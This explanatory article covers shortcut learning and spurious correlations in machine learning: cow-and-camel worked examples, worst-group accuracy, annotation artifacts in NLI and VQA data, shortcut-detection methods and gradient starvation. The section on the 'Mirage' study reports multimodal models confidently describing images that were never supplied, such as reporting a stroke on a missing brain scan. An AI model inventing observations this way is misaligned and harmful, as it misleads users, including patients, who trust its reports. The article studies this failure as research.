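# Shortcut learning and memorization leaks: why models that pass their tests fail on new combinations of familiar parts

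## Rules, shortcuts and memorized combinations

In machine learning, shortcut learning means that a model has learned a decision rule that works on data resembling its training data but relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict fairly well from that hospital's usual pneumonia rate while having learned little about pneumonia itself.

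A model can also fit its training data by memorizing the combinations that occur there. Either strategy can produce an excellent test score, but can fail when familiar parts appear in new combinations. A model that fails this way lacks compositional generalization, the ability to give correct answers on new combinations of parts that appeared separately in training.

### One dataset, three strategies

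*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a thought experiment about telling cows from camels. Most pictures of cows come from green pastures and most pictures of camels from deserts, so a network can reduce its training error by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose there are 1,000 labelled photographs, and three strategies for labelling them. The intended rule uses the animal's shape and ignores the ground. The second strategy uses the background only: grass means cow, sand means camel. The third is a lookup table with one entry for each pairing of animal and ground that occurred in training. (This table is an idealization. It identifies both parts perfectly and has no way of getting from the parts to a pairing it lacks.)

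| Photographs | Number | Intended rule | Background only | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | all right | all right | all right |
| Cow on sand | 25 | all right | all wrong | all right |
| Camel on grass | 25 | all right | all wrong | all right |
| Camel on sand | 475 | all right | all right | all right |
| Score on a random split | | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Score on conflicting examples | 50 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
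| Cows on sand, if training had none | 25 | 100% | 0% | no entry |

The background gives the right answer for 950 of 1,000 photographs and the wrong one for the other 50. The lookup table appears to do as well as the intended rule until the last row, where the training set leaves out the 25 cows on sand. The remaining photographs still include 475 cows and 475 stretches of sand, so both parts are familiar, but the lookup table has no entry for the pair and can only output a default or a guess.

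In this example, shape is the core feature, the property that determines the right answer under the intended rule, and the ground is the spurious feature. The 950 photographs in which the ground predicts the right label are aligned examples, and the other 50 are conflicting examples.

Which feature counts as core depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that works with a similar dataset of landbirds and waterbirds, points out that if the task were to sort the pictures by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird would be spurious. The survey defines a correlation as spurious if it links the target to a feature that is not relevant to the intended task, even if the correlation is perfect. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those introduced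 by data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

A formula alone cannot make this distinction. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as a label and an attribute for which $P(\text{label}\mid\text{attribute}) \neq P(\text{label})$. Grass meets this definition, since $P(\text{cow}) = 0.5$ and $P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass}) = 475/500 = 0.95$, but so does a cow's shape, since $P(\text{cow}\mid\text{cow shape}) = 1$. The inequality holds for every predictive attribute, so someone who knows the task has to decide which attributes are legitimate. *UNMASK* also allows for a trained model that relies on only some of the correlations in its data, so finding a shortcut in a dataset doesn't prove that a given model uses it.

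### Groups and splits

Average accuracy doesn't show how a model performs on the 50 conflicting photographs, so researchers measure accuracy separately for each group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) defines a group as one label paired with one value of the spurious feature. In the cow and camel example, two animals and two backgrounds make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, and it is 0% for a model that uses only the background.

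Real networks fall somewhere in between. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset, which shows birds against land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training image correctly, but its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy. A network trained the same way on photographs of celebrities, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, scored 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

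Worst-group accuracy is unreliable when a group has few examples. A test set of 200 photographs, drawn at random from the 1,000 above, would contain about five cows on sand, so each mistake on one of them would lower that group's score by about 20 points. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that this scarcity made validation data unreliable for choosing between models or tuning them.

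The other choice is where the test examples come from. The training distribution is the process that supplies the training examples, including how often each pairing occurs, and the test distribution is the equivalent process for the test examples. In a random split, the test set is a random portion of the data, so the two distributions are identical. A combination split holds out every example of certain pairings, but each part of those pairings still occurs in training. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) uses this design, training models on some combinations of components and testing them on all the others.

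The average score on a random split is a poor guide to whether a model has learned the intended rule or the shortcut, because both score high. They give the same answer on 95% of the photographs. The background strategy gets the other 5%, the conflicting examples, wrong, but a shape-based model might also lose five points to blurred pictures and half-hidden animals. The shape-based model's errors would be scattered over all four groups, while the background strategy's would all fall in two, so a breakdown of the score by group can distinguish them if the test set has enough conflicting examples. If the data had no conflicting examples, the two strategies would agree on every photograph in a random split, and no breakdown could distinguish them.

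Arjovsky and colleagues add that shuffling data discards evidence. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stood in green pastures, and 90% in another. Comparing the two sets of photographs would show that the link between cow and grass varies while the link between cow and shape does not. Once the photographs are pooled and shuffled, that comparison is no longer possible. The original NIST collection of handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the popular MNIST training and test sets mix them in the same way.

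A combination split can leave the intended rule ambiguous. If it held out both cows on sand and camels on grass, every cow in training would stand on grass and every camel on sand. Background would then fit the training data as well as shape, so a model that learned to use background would fail the test even though nothing in the training data showed that shape was the intended rule.

### Nested sets of decision rules

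Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested sets. The outermost set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "any picture with a white pixel is a cow". The second set contains the rules that fit the training data. One of these is a table that stores each whole training photograph with its label. It fails on any new photograph, even one from a random split, which is ordinary overfitting. The third set contains the rules that also succeed on a random split, including shortcuts. The innermost set contains the intended solution, which also works on suitably chosen data from a different distribution.

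Their demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules correctly classify both the training images and a randomly split test set: shape, location, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A plain three-layer network learned location. When the researchers placed the shapes so that location no longer predicted the class, its accuracy fell to chance. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have learned this shortcut. Which rule a model learns therefore depends on its architecture as well as on which rules fit the data.

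The account depends on somebody knowing what solution was intended, and Geirhos and colleagues admit that this is subjective. Nobody will dispute the intended solution for stars and moons, but they point out that people mostly cannot write one down for harder problems, which is why people turned to machine learning.

An older name for the problem, the "Clever Hans" effect, comes from a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof, and a commission that investigated in 1904 found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether Hans could see the questioner and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He had been responding to small, unintentional changes in people's posture and expression as the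 taps approached the right number. More ordinary performances would never have revealed this, because the cue always accompanied the correct answer. Delzer and Bender complain that researchers on "Clever Hans" effects, shortcut learning and several related topics study the same failure but mostly cite only their own communities.

### What gradient descent picks

If several rules fit the training data, training has to end up at one of them. Gradient descent starts from some setting of the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. It calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the training error, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

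Two weights are enough to see what this does. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand. The model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which should come to $+1$ for cows and $-1$ for camels. Suppose that all the training photographs are aligned. Cows on grass then require

$$w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

and camels on sand require the same thing with the signs reversed. Infinitely many settings satisfy this. One is $(1, 0)$, the intended rule. Another is $(0, 1)$, the background alone, and $(3, -2)$ works too.

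If gradient descent starts at $(0, 0)$, with squared error and a step size of 0.1, both weights change by the same amount at each step because both inputs are equally large. The weights go to $(0.2, 0.2)$, then $(0.32, 0.32)$, then $(0.392, 0.392)$, and approach $(0.5, 0.5)$. The squares of those final weights sum to 0.5, against 1 for either pure strategy and 13 for $(3, -2)$. No other weights that fit the data have a smaller sum of squares, so $(0.5, 0.5)$ is the minimum-norm solution. The tutorial *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general theorem that, for linear models with linearly independent examples and more weights than examples, gradient descent converges to the minimum-norm solution if it starts at zero and uses a small enough fixed step.

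For a cow on sand, the trained model outputs $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which favours neither cow nor camel. The training procedure has no preference for shape over ground. If the ground were encoded as $\pm 2$ instead of $\pm 1$, the weights would end at $(0.2, 0.4)$, and the model would output $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$ for a cow on sand, classifying it as a camel.

The example is exact, but it supports only limited conclusions. A single cow on sand in the training set would add the requirement $w_1 - w_2 = 1$ and force the weights to $(1, 0)$. A large network could keep the shortcut and use spare weights to fit the exceptions one by one, which a two-weight model cannot do. The minimum-norm result also depends on the training procedure. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) notes that coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time, might reach a different solution. Here it could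 adjust $w_1$ first, which would remove the error, and stop at the intended rule by luck. Lippl and Stachenfeld rely on minimum norm only for kernel models, which train a linear readout on a fixed internal representation, and for networks that behave approximately like kernel models.

### Shortcuts, memorization leaks and data leakage

The same arithmetic produces a different failure if $x_2$ is instead 1 for the specific pairing "cow on grass" and 0 for everything else. If the training photographs show only cows on grass, the weights must again satisfy $w_1 + w_2 = 1$, and gradient descent again ends at $(0.5, 0.5)$. For a cow on sand, shape contributes 0.5 and the stored pairing contributes 0, so the output is 0.5 instead of the correct 1.

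Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak. The model has partly learned the rule, but it also fits the training data partly by putting weight on a conjunction, a specific set of parts occurring together, and that weight contributes nothing when the combination is new. A classifier that reports "cow" for anything above zero would still get this photograph right, but a model that has to report a quantity would be off by half. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's addition experiments, predictions for new pairs were too small in the same way.

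A model that learns a shortcut uses too little of the input. For example, it may identify an animal from the background and ignore the animal itself. When the two conflict, the background pushes the output toward the wrong answer. A model with a memorization leak relies on something too specific, such as a particular combination of parts, and loses that contribution to its output when the combination is new. The same network can have both problems.

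Memorization means fitting a training example through features specific to that example or combination, and it is not always harmful. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) cites earlier work showing that near-optimal performance requires memorization when the data contain many rare cases. A model that memorizes can also contain a general rule. *Reason to Rote* (2025) studied language models that had memorized wrong labels. The internal pathways behind the memorized answers appeared to contain the pathways for the general rule, and memorizing the wrong labels did little damage on test cases. Evidence that a model has memorized some of its training data is therefore not enough to predict how it will do on new combinations.

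Data leakage is a fault in the evaluation and a separate problem from a memorization leak, despite the similar name. It occurs when test material gets into the training data. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news dataset, points out that duplicate records on both sides of the split are a recognized instance. Suppose the photographer of the cows and camels shot in bursts, and near-identical frames ended up in both the training and test sets. Even a crude table of whole photographs, matching each test picture to its closest stored one, would then score well on a random split. Removing the duplicates would lower that score, but the background-only strategy would stay at 95% because it doesn't depend on having seen the photograph before.

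## Finding the shortcuts a dataset offers

The spurious feature in the cow and camel example was known from the start, but real datasets seldom come with a list of their spurious features. The easiest first step in finding them is to tabulate the labels against whatever attributes the collectors recorded, such as the hospital or the scanner. An auditor can then score single cues inside the input, such as individual words, and train a model on only part of the input. The last step is to examine a trained model to find out which of the available shortcuts it uses.

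### Recorded attributes

A cross-tabulation counts the examples for each pairing of label and attribute, as the table of cows and camels did. It shows how well the attribute predicts the label, but a network can only exploit an attribute that it can recover from the input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which introduces an auditing method called G-AUDIT, therefore ranks attributes by utility and detectability. Its forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), defines utility as how much information the attribute gives about the label. Detectability is how well a model can recover the attribute from the input.

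The attributes to worry about are both useful for predicting the label and easy to detect, like the ground in the cow and camel pictures. With 500 animals of each kind, the odds are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty about the label. Once the ground is known, the odds become 95 to 5 and 0.29 bits remain, so the ground has a utility of 0.71 bits. A photographer's name in the file records might predict the animal perfectly and still be harmless if nothing in the picture revealed who took it. Time of day would be easy to detect but wouldn't help predict the animal if both animals were photographed at the same mix of times.

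Looking through the images is not a substitute for this screening, because some artifacts are nearly imperceptible. *Data AUDIT* reports, based on hundreds of trained models, that its screening reliably identified such artifacts, and it also applies the method to a popular skin-lesion dataset. Colour calibration charts, which appear in some of the skin images in the ISIC collection, are a much more visible shortcut. The editorial *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis"* describes work by Nauta and colleagues in which these charts made a classifier's predictions unreliable. They largely removed the shortcut by painting charts into all the images. In G-AUDIT's terms, the chart was still just as visible, but its presence no longer carried information about the diagnosis.

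G-AUDIT can only rank attributes that somebody recorded. If nobody noted which images contained a chart, there is no column to tabulate.

### Scoring a single word

Text is easier in this respect because every word is already an attribute of the example that contains it. Much of the work on shortcuts in text concerns natural language inference, the task of deciding how one sentence (the hypothesis) relates to another (the premise). The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, "contradiction" if it makes it definitely false, and "neutral" if the hypothesis might be true.

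To build SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 such pairs, crowd workers read image captions and wrote one hypothesis per label for each. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, which a worker contradicted by writing that she was not taking money for any of them. Adding a negation is a quick way to contradict a caption, so negation words became a cue for the contradiction label. Patterns like this, which come from the way people wrote or labelled the data, are called annotation artifacts.

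How strong is such a cue? Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, list "no" with 31 occurrences in SNLI hypotheses, 84% of them in contradictions, which makes 26. The conditional probability of a contradiction given "no" is therefore 26/31. If the word carried no information, it would be about 1/3, because the three labels are about equally common. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the two:

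$$\text{PMI} = \ln\frac{P(\text{contradiction}\mid\text{no})}{P(\text{contradiction})} = \ln\frac{26/31}{1/3} \approx 0.92.$$

A PMI of zero means no association. Here, contradictions are about 2.5 times as common among hypotheses containing "no" as they are overall.

PMI takes no account of how much evidence there is. The word "opposing" occurs five times in the same counts, always in entailments, and so has a higher PMI than "no". Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to every count before computing PMI, which would turn five out of five into 105 out of 305. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a significance test instead. With $\hat p$ for the observed share, $p_0$ for the share expected if the word is uninformative, and $n$ for the number of occurrences, the test statistic is

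$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}} = \frac{26/31 - 1/3}{\sqrt{(1/3)(2/3)/31}} \approx 6.0.$$

The count of 26 is therefore about six standard deviations above the 10.3 expected by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested about 28,000 words, so a few will have high $z$ values by chance. To account for this, they divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words (a Bonferroni correction), which sets the threshold at a $z$ of roughly 5.

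| Word | Label | Occurrences | Share with that label | PMI | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 108 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 12.0 |
| Nobody | contradiction | 52 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10.2 |
| no | contradiction | 31 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 6.0 |
| opposing | entailment | 5 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 3.2 |
| a very common word (invented) | neutral | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 7.8 |

The first four rows use the counts from Poliak and colleagues. "Nobody" and "opposing" have the same PMI, but only "Nobody" exceeds the significance threshold. The formula is a poor approximation for the five occurrences of "opposing", but the exact probability of five out of five, 1/243, is also far from significant after the correction. The invented word in the last row has almost no PMI but easily exceeds the threshold. Gardner and colleagues found real words of this kind, including "for" and "to", which had the two highest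 $z$ values for "neutral".

Gardner and colleagues define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature, taken alone, gives any information about the label. They argue that language understanding is such a task, so they regard any correlation between a single feature and the label as an artifact. Even "amazing" in a film review is spurious by this definition, since a reviewer can negate it or use it sarcastically. Excluding all simple features seems too strict for some purposes, and Gardner and colleagues themselves accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment labels.

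In their model of how artifacts arise, a word is equally common with two labels, but the people building the dataset discard a fraction $r$ of the examples in which it appears with the second label. The share with the first label then becomes $1/(2-r)$. If $r = 0.5$, 50 examples with each label become 50 and 25, and the share is 2/3. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share at 2/3, but $z$ grows with the square root of the number of occurrences. A larger dataset will therefore have more words above the threshold, though this is partly because the test is more sensitive rather than because the cues are stronger.

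Gardner and colleagues tested whether models pick up correlations this weak by feeding single words to a language model trained on SNLI. They compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ for each label to the 50 with the lowest. The high-scoring words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. For a similar model on a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference was only 2.2 points. One-word inputs are very unnatural, as they admit, and a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

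### Training on part of the input

Word counts measure one feature at a time. A classifier trained on part of the input can combine all the cues in that part, including ones nobody thought to count. If the label depends on how two sentences relate, a classifier given only one of them, the hypothesis, should do no better than always choosing the most common label. Any higher accuracy must come from cues in the hypothesis alone.

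Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on single words and adjacent word pairs from the hypotheses. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for such guessing. Poliak and colleagues used a neural sentence encoder and scored a similar 69.0% on SNLI. Their hypothesis-only models clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of the ten datasets they tried.

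A high score doesn't show which cue a model used, and the cues varied. In SNLI, neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, with a median of 9 words, while 60% of entailed hypotheses had 7 or fewer. The instructions given to annotators may have introduced other cues. Their example of an entailment rewrote dogs running through a field as "animals outdoors", and both words ranked among the strongest cues for entailment. In another dataset, whose creators had replaced words automatically, the cue seemed to be bad grammar. Poliak and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that 88% of the hypotheses correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those correctly labelled as not entailed.

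Some of the accuracy came from world knowledge. One dataset contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which a model can label without the premise because experts are people. Poliak and colleagues don't consider this strictly wrong, but an item that a model can answer this way does little to test inference.

To see how much full models gained from these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into an "easy" part, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore made it look better than it was, but 72.7% is still far above chance, so the model must have used the premise as well. The hard part also has artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes "no" a sign of the other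 two labels.

By contrast, hypothesis-only models did poorly on the data from *Adversarial NLI* (2019). In the second of its three rounds, a full model scored 43.3% and a hypothesis-only version 42.6%. Access to the premise hardly helped, because the test was so hard that the full model failed as well, so the low hypothesis-only score is less reassuring than it would look on its own.

A partial-input model can also score low on a dataset that contains a shortcut, as Feng and colleagues warned in 2019. Suppose half of all premises and half of all hypotheses mention a dog, whatever the label. In entailments, either both sentences mention one or neither does, and in all other pairs exactly one does. Neither sentence alone helps predict the label, but a model that compares them for mentions of a dog can get a perfect score without understanding either. Real datasets have milder versions of this.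 In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, and a hypothesis-only model cannot detect this overlap.

### Answer priors in questions about images

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. The equivalent shortcut is an answer prior, the usual answer to a type of question, regardless of the image. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of questions in the VQA dataset beginning "What sport is". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. The people writing the questions could see the images and rarely asked about things that weren't there.

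Goyal and colleagues balanced the answers question by question, because if "yes" and "no" were only equally common overall, a model could still guess the answer from each question's wording. They showed workers an image's 24 nearest neighbours and asked them to pick one for which the same question made sense but had a different answer. A model that ignores the image must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong. Workers found no suitable image for 22% of the questions, and in about 9% of cases the new image turned out to have the same answer as the old one.

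A question-only model trained on the original data scored 48.2% on the original test questions and 41.4% on the balanced ones. The best model with access to the images fell almost as much, from 60.4% to 54.2%, as one would expect if it had relied on the same priors. Retraining on a balanced set of similar size raised its score to 56.1%, while the question-only model stayed at 41.5%. A later rearrangement of the data, VQA-CP, made the common answers differ between training and testing.

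### Image questions without the image

Most researchers can't afford to retrain current multimodal models, which accept both text and images, on questions alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) instead tested finished models without the images and didn't mention that they were missing. They used six benchmarks and four models released in 2025 (Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5). On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

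The models rarely noted in their answers that there was no image. On a separate set of 200 questions, all the models tested confidently described non-existent images more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions mirages. For example, when asked about a brain scan without being given one, Gemini-3-Pro reported a stroke in the left hemisphere.

The 70–80% figure includes lucky guesses. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly without the images. That is 43.8%, compared with 61.5% with the images, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. But the questions have five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. Subtracting 20 points from both scores leaves 23.8 and 41.5, which means the model kept 57% of its above-chance accuracy, still a lot for a test of vision.

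Asadi and colleagues also claim that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them, but their counts don't quite support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 335 MicroVQA questions (32.1%) correctly without images and scored 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. The counts come from a later part of the study, so a separate run might explain the discrepancy.

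Part of the accuracy must come from cues in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model, with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from a chest X-ray benchmark with the images removed. On held-out questions it beat all the large multimodal models they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. As in the hypothesis-only experiment, the benchmark's wording was enough for a high score. The large models' accuracy may also come from public test questions in their training data. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's score, which fits either explanation.

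The wording of the test also matters. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tried when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Benchmark builders often use this kind of prompt to remove questions that don't need an image, so they probably miss some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in a different mode when it behaves as if an image were present, but they did not examine its internal workings, and an instruction to guess might just make it more cautious.

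Asadi and colleagues also propose a cleaning procedure, B-Clean, which discards every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. It cut MicroVQA from 1,042 questions to 240, and GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. Both drops overstate the problem. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, and B-Clean would discard all of those. Every model got the remaining questions wrong without the image, so they resemble a set of conflicting examples, which would explain how a model could score below the 20% expected from guessing. They recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

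How much questions depend on their images varies widely by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that for 46.1% of the questions across ten domains, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points, depending on the domain, so an average over domains could hide a benchmark that hardly tests vision.

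None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that the output alone cannot reveal this, and compares the answers with and without the image as a stand-in. But a model could give the same correct answer both times by relying on the wording when the image is missing and on the image when it is present.

### Starting from a trained model

Attribution maps can help show whether a model relies on a cue by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. A single map might show that a cow classifier responded to the grass in one photograph. Reading thousands of maps is impractical, so Spectral Relevance Analysis, which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, groups similar maps across the dataset. Each cluster represents a strategy the model uses repeatedly, and a person can inspect a few examples from each. A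 cluster of cow photographs whose maps highlight only the grass would expose the background shortcut, even if nobody had suspected it beforehand.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a related idea on sound, where they could check the answer. They trained classifiers on clips in which a target sound always came with a second one, such as applause with laughter, and measured recall with and without the second sound. For liquid sounds paired with female speech, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when the speech was absent. Recall also fell significantly for three other pairs. For dogs paired with ticking clocks, it stayed at about 0.79, so the classifier showed no sign of using the clock as a cue, even though it was available throughout training.

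The method for finding the shortcuts masks short stretches of audio to see which ones affect the prediction. Six audio-language models describe the stretches that do, and another language model collects the recurring descriptions and keeps those that at least three of the six agree on. The method named the second sound for three of the four shortcuts the classifiers had learned. For the fourth, birds with wind, it produced only "continuous sound", so a person would have to listen to the audio to identify the second sound.

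Requiring several methods to agree helps because individual detectors give false alarms. *ShortKit-ML* compared 12 detectors on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a pretrained network produces from its inputs. Three flagged a shortcut in synthetic data that contained none. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed these false alarms but would also have missed the weakest planted shortcut, which only five detected.

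*UNMASK* goes further and changes the input. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short function that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the classifier predicts that label unusually often on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. For the patterns that pass, a language model makes small edits that remove the pattern but preserve the correct answer. The function confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls significantly after these edits, *UNMASK* counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

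On MultiNLI this process produced ten patterns, including negation in the hypothesis and several forms of word overlap. BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine of them, and its successor RoBERTa used six. Neither used a pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although the odds of the associated label were ten times as high with the pattern as without it (an odds ratio of 10). *UNMASK* cites Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) on such unused correlations.

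In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. When several patterns occurred in the same text, the method removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one. On film reviews, the method found that the classifier used none of the 13 patterns tested, all of them sentiment words. *UNMASK* takes this as a sign that the check works, since those words are relevant to the task. But an edit that preserves a review's sentiment presumably leaves other sentiment words in place, and the classifier could have relied on those. *UNMASK* also can't test a shortcut that nobody can write as a rule in code, such as a writing style.

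## Predicting which cue a network will learn

A network doesn't learn every shortcut in a dataset, as *UNMASK* found with BERT. Which ones it learns depends partly on how large each feature is in the input, as in the two-weight model of cows and camels. Size has the same effect under the logistic loss, which is often used to train classifiers.

Suppose the spurious feature enters the input as $\pm 2$ and the core feature as $\pm 0.5$, and both predict the label perfectly in training. The model outputs $2w_s s + 0.5w_c c$, where $s$ and $c$ are the signs of the two features. Its margin on an example is the output multiplied by the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The logistic loss (also called cross-entropy) is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ for a margin $m$. It keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. All the training examples are aligned and have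 the same margin, $m = 2w_s + 0.5w_c$, so a gradient descent step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_s = \frac{2\eta}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad \Delta w_c = \frac{0.5\,\eta}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Both weights start at zero, so $w_s$ is always four times $w_c$. The model multiplies each weight by the size of its feature again, so the ratio of their contributions to the output is 16 to 1. After one step of size 1, the weights are 1 and 0.25, and the contributions are 2 and 0.125. On a conflicting example the contributions have opposite signs and the margin is $0.125 - 2 = -1.875$, so the model gets it wrong. Further training increases both contributions but leaves their ratio at 16 to 1, so the model continues to get conflicting examples wrong.

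### Gradient starvation

Both updates contain the factor $1/(1+e^m)$, which measures how much error is left to correct. It falls from 0.5 to 0.107 in the first step, almost entirely because of the spurious feature. With the core feature alone, it would fall only to 0.469. After 100 steps the core feature contributes about 0.36 to the output, compared with about 3.1 if it were the only feature.

This effect is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki and colleagues extended it to features of different strength in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). By their definition, one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second.

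Their demonstration uses two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

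Pezeshki and colleagues prove that starvation occurs for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof treats a very wide network as a kernel model, so it does not account for changes in the network's internal representation. Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalizes large outputs instead of large weights. This prevents the strong feature from driving the error towards zero by itself, and it restored the curved boundary in the crescent example.

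One measure of a feature's strength combines how well the feature predicts the label with how easily the network learns it. Predicting what a network will learn from a new dataset requires knowing the two separately.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the share of examples on which the feature's sign gives the right label. They varied availability mainly by multiplying a feature by a constant before adding it to the input. They fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and gave the spurious feature equal or lower predictivity but higher availability. Because the two features were correlated, even the best possible classifier would rely somewhat on the spurious one, so they measured shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the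 spurious feature minus that of the best classifier.

When two features were equally predictive, networks favoured the more available one. If the difference in availability was large enough, they favoured it even when it was less predictive. In one set of experiments, the spurious feature was 64 times as large as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85. The bias grew as the researchers added layers. The researchers found the same bias in images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the label. ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This might help explain why networks use backgrounds, which usually take up more of a picture than the object does.

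Linear models, however, were nearly unbiased, unlike in the 16-to-1 calculation, because Hermann and colleagues used overlapping classes, where no boundary gets every training example right. The logistic loss then has one best linear solution. Making a feature four times as large only divides its best weight by four, and the predictions stay the same. In the two-weight example, infinitely many directions fit the data perfectly, and the size of the features determines which one the model learns. Availability can therefore bias a linear model too, if the classes are separable or training stops early. For networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs), Hermann and colleagues derive a bias even with overlapping classes, though they need several approximations.

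The two properties are harder to separate on real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses its own measure of availability and finds that it rises as the spurious feature's correlation with the label rises. On Waterbirds, where several shortcuts were present at once, the measure could not detect one that the network learned later than another.

### Simple features and complex ones

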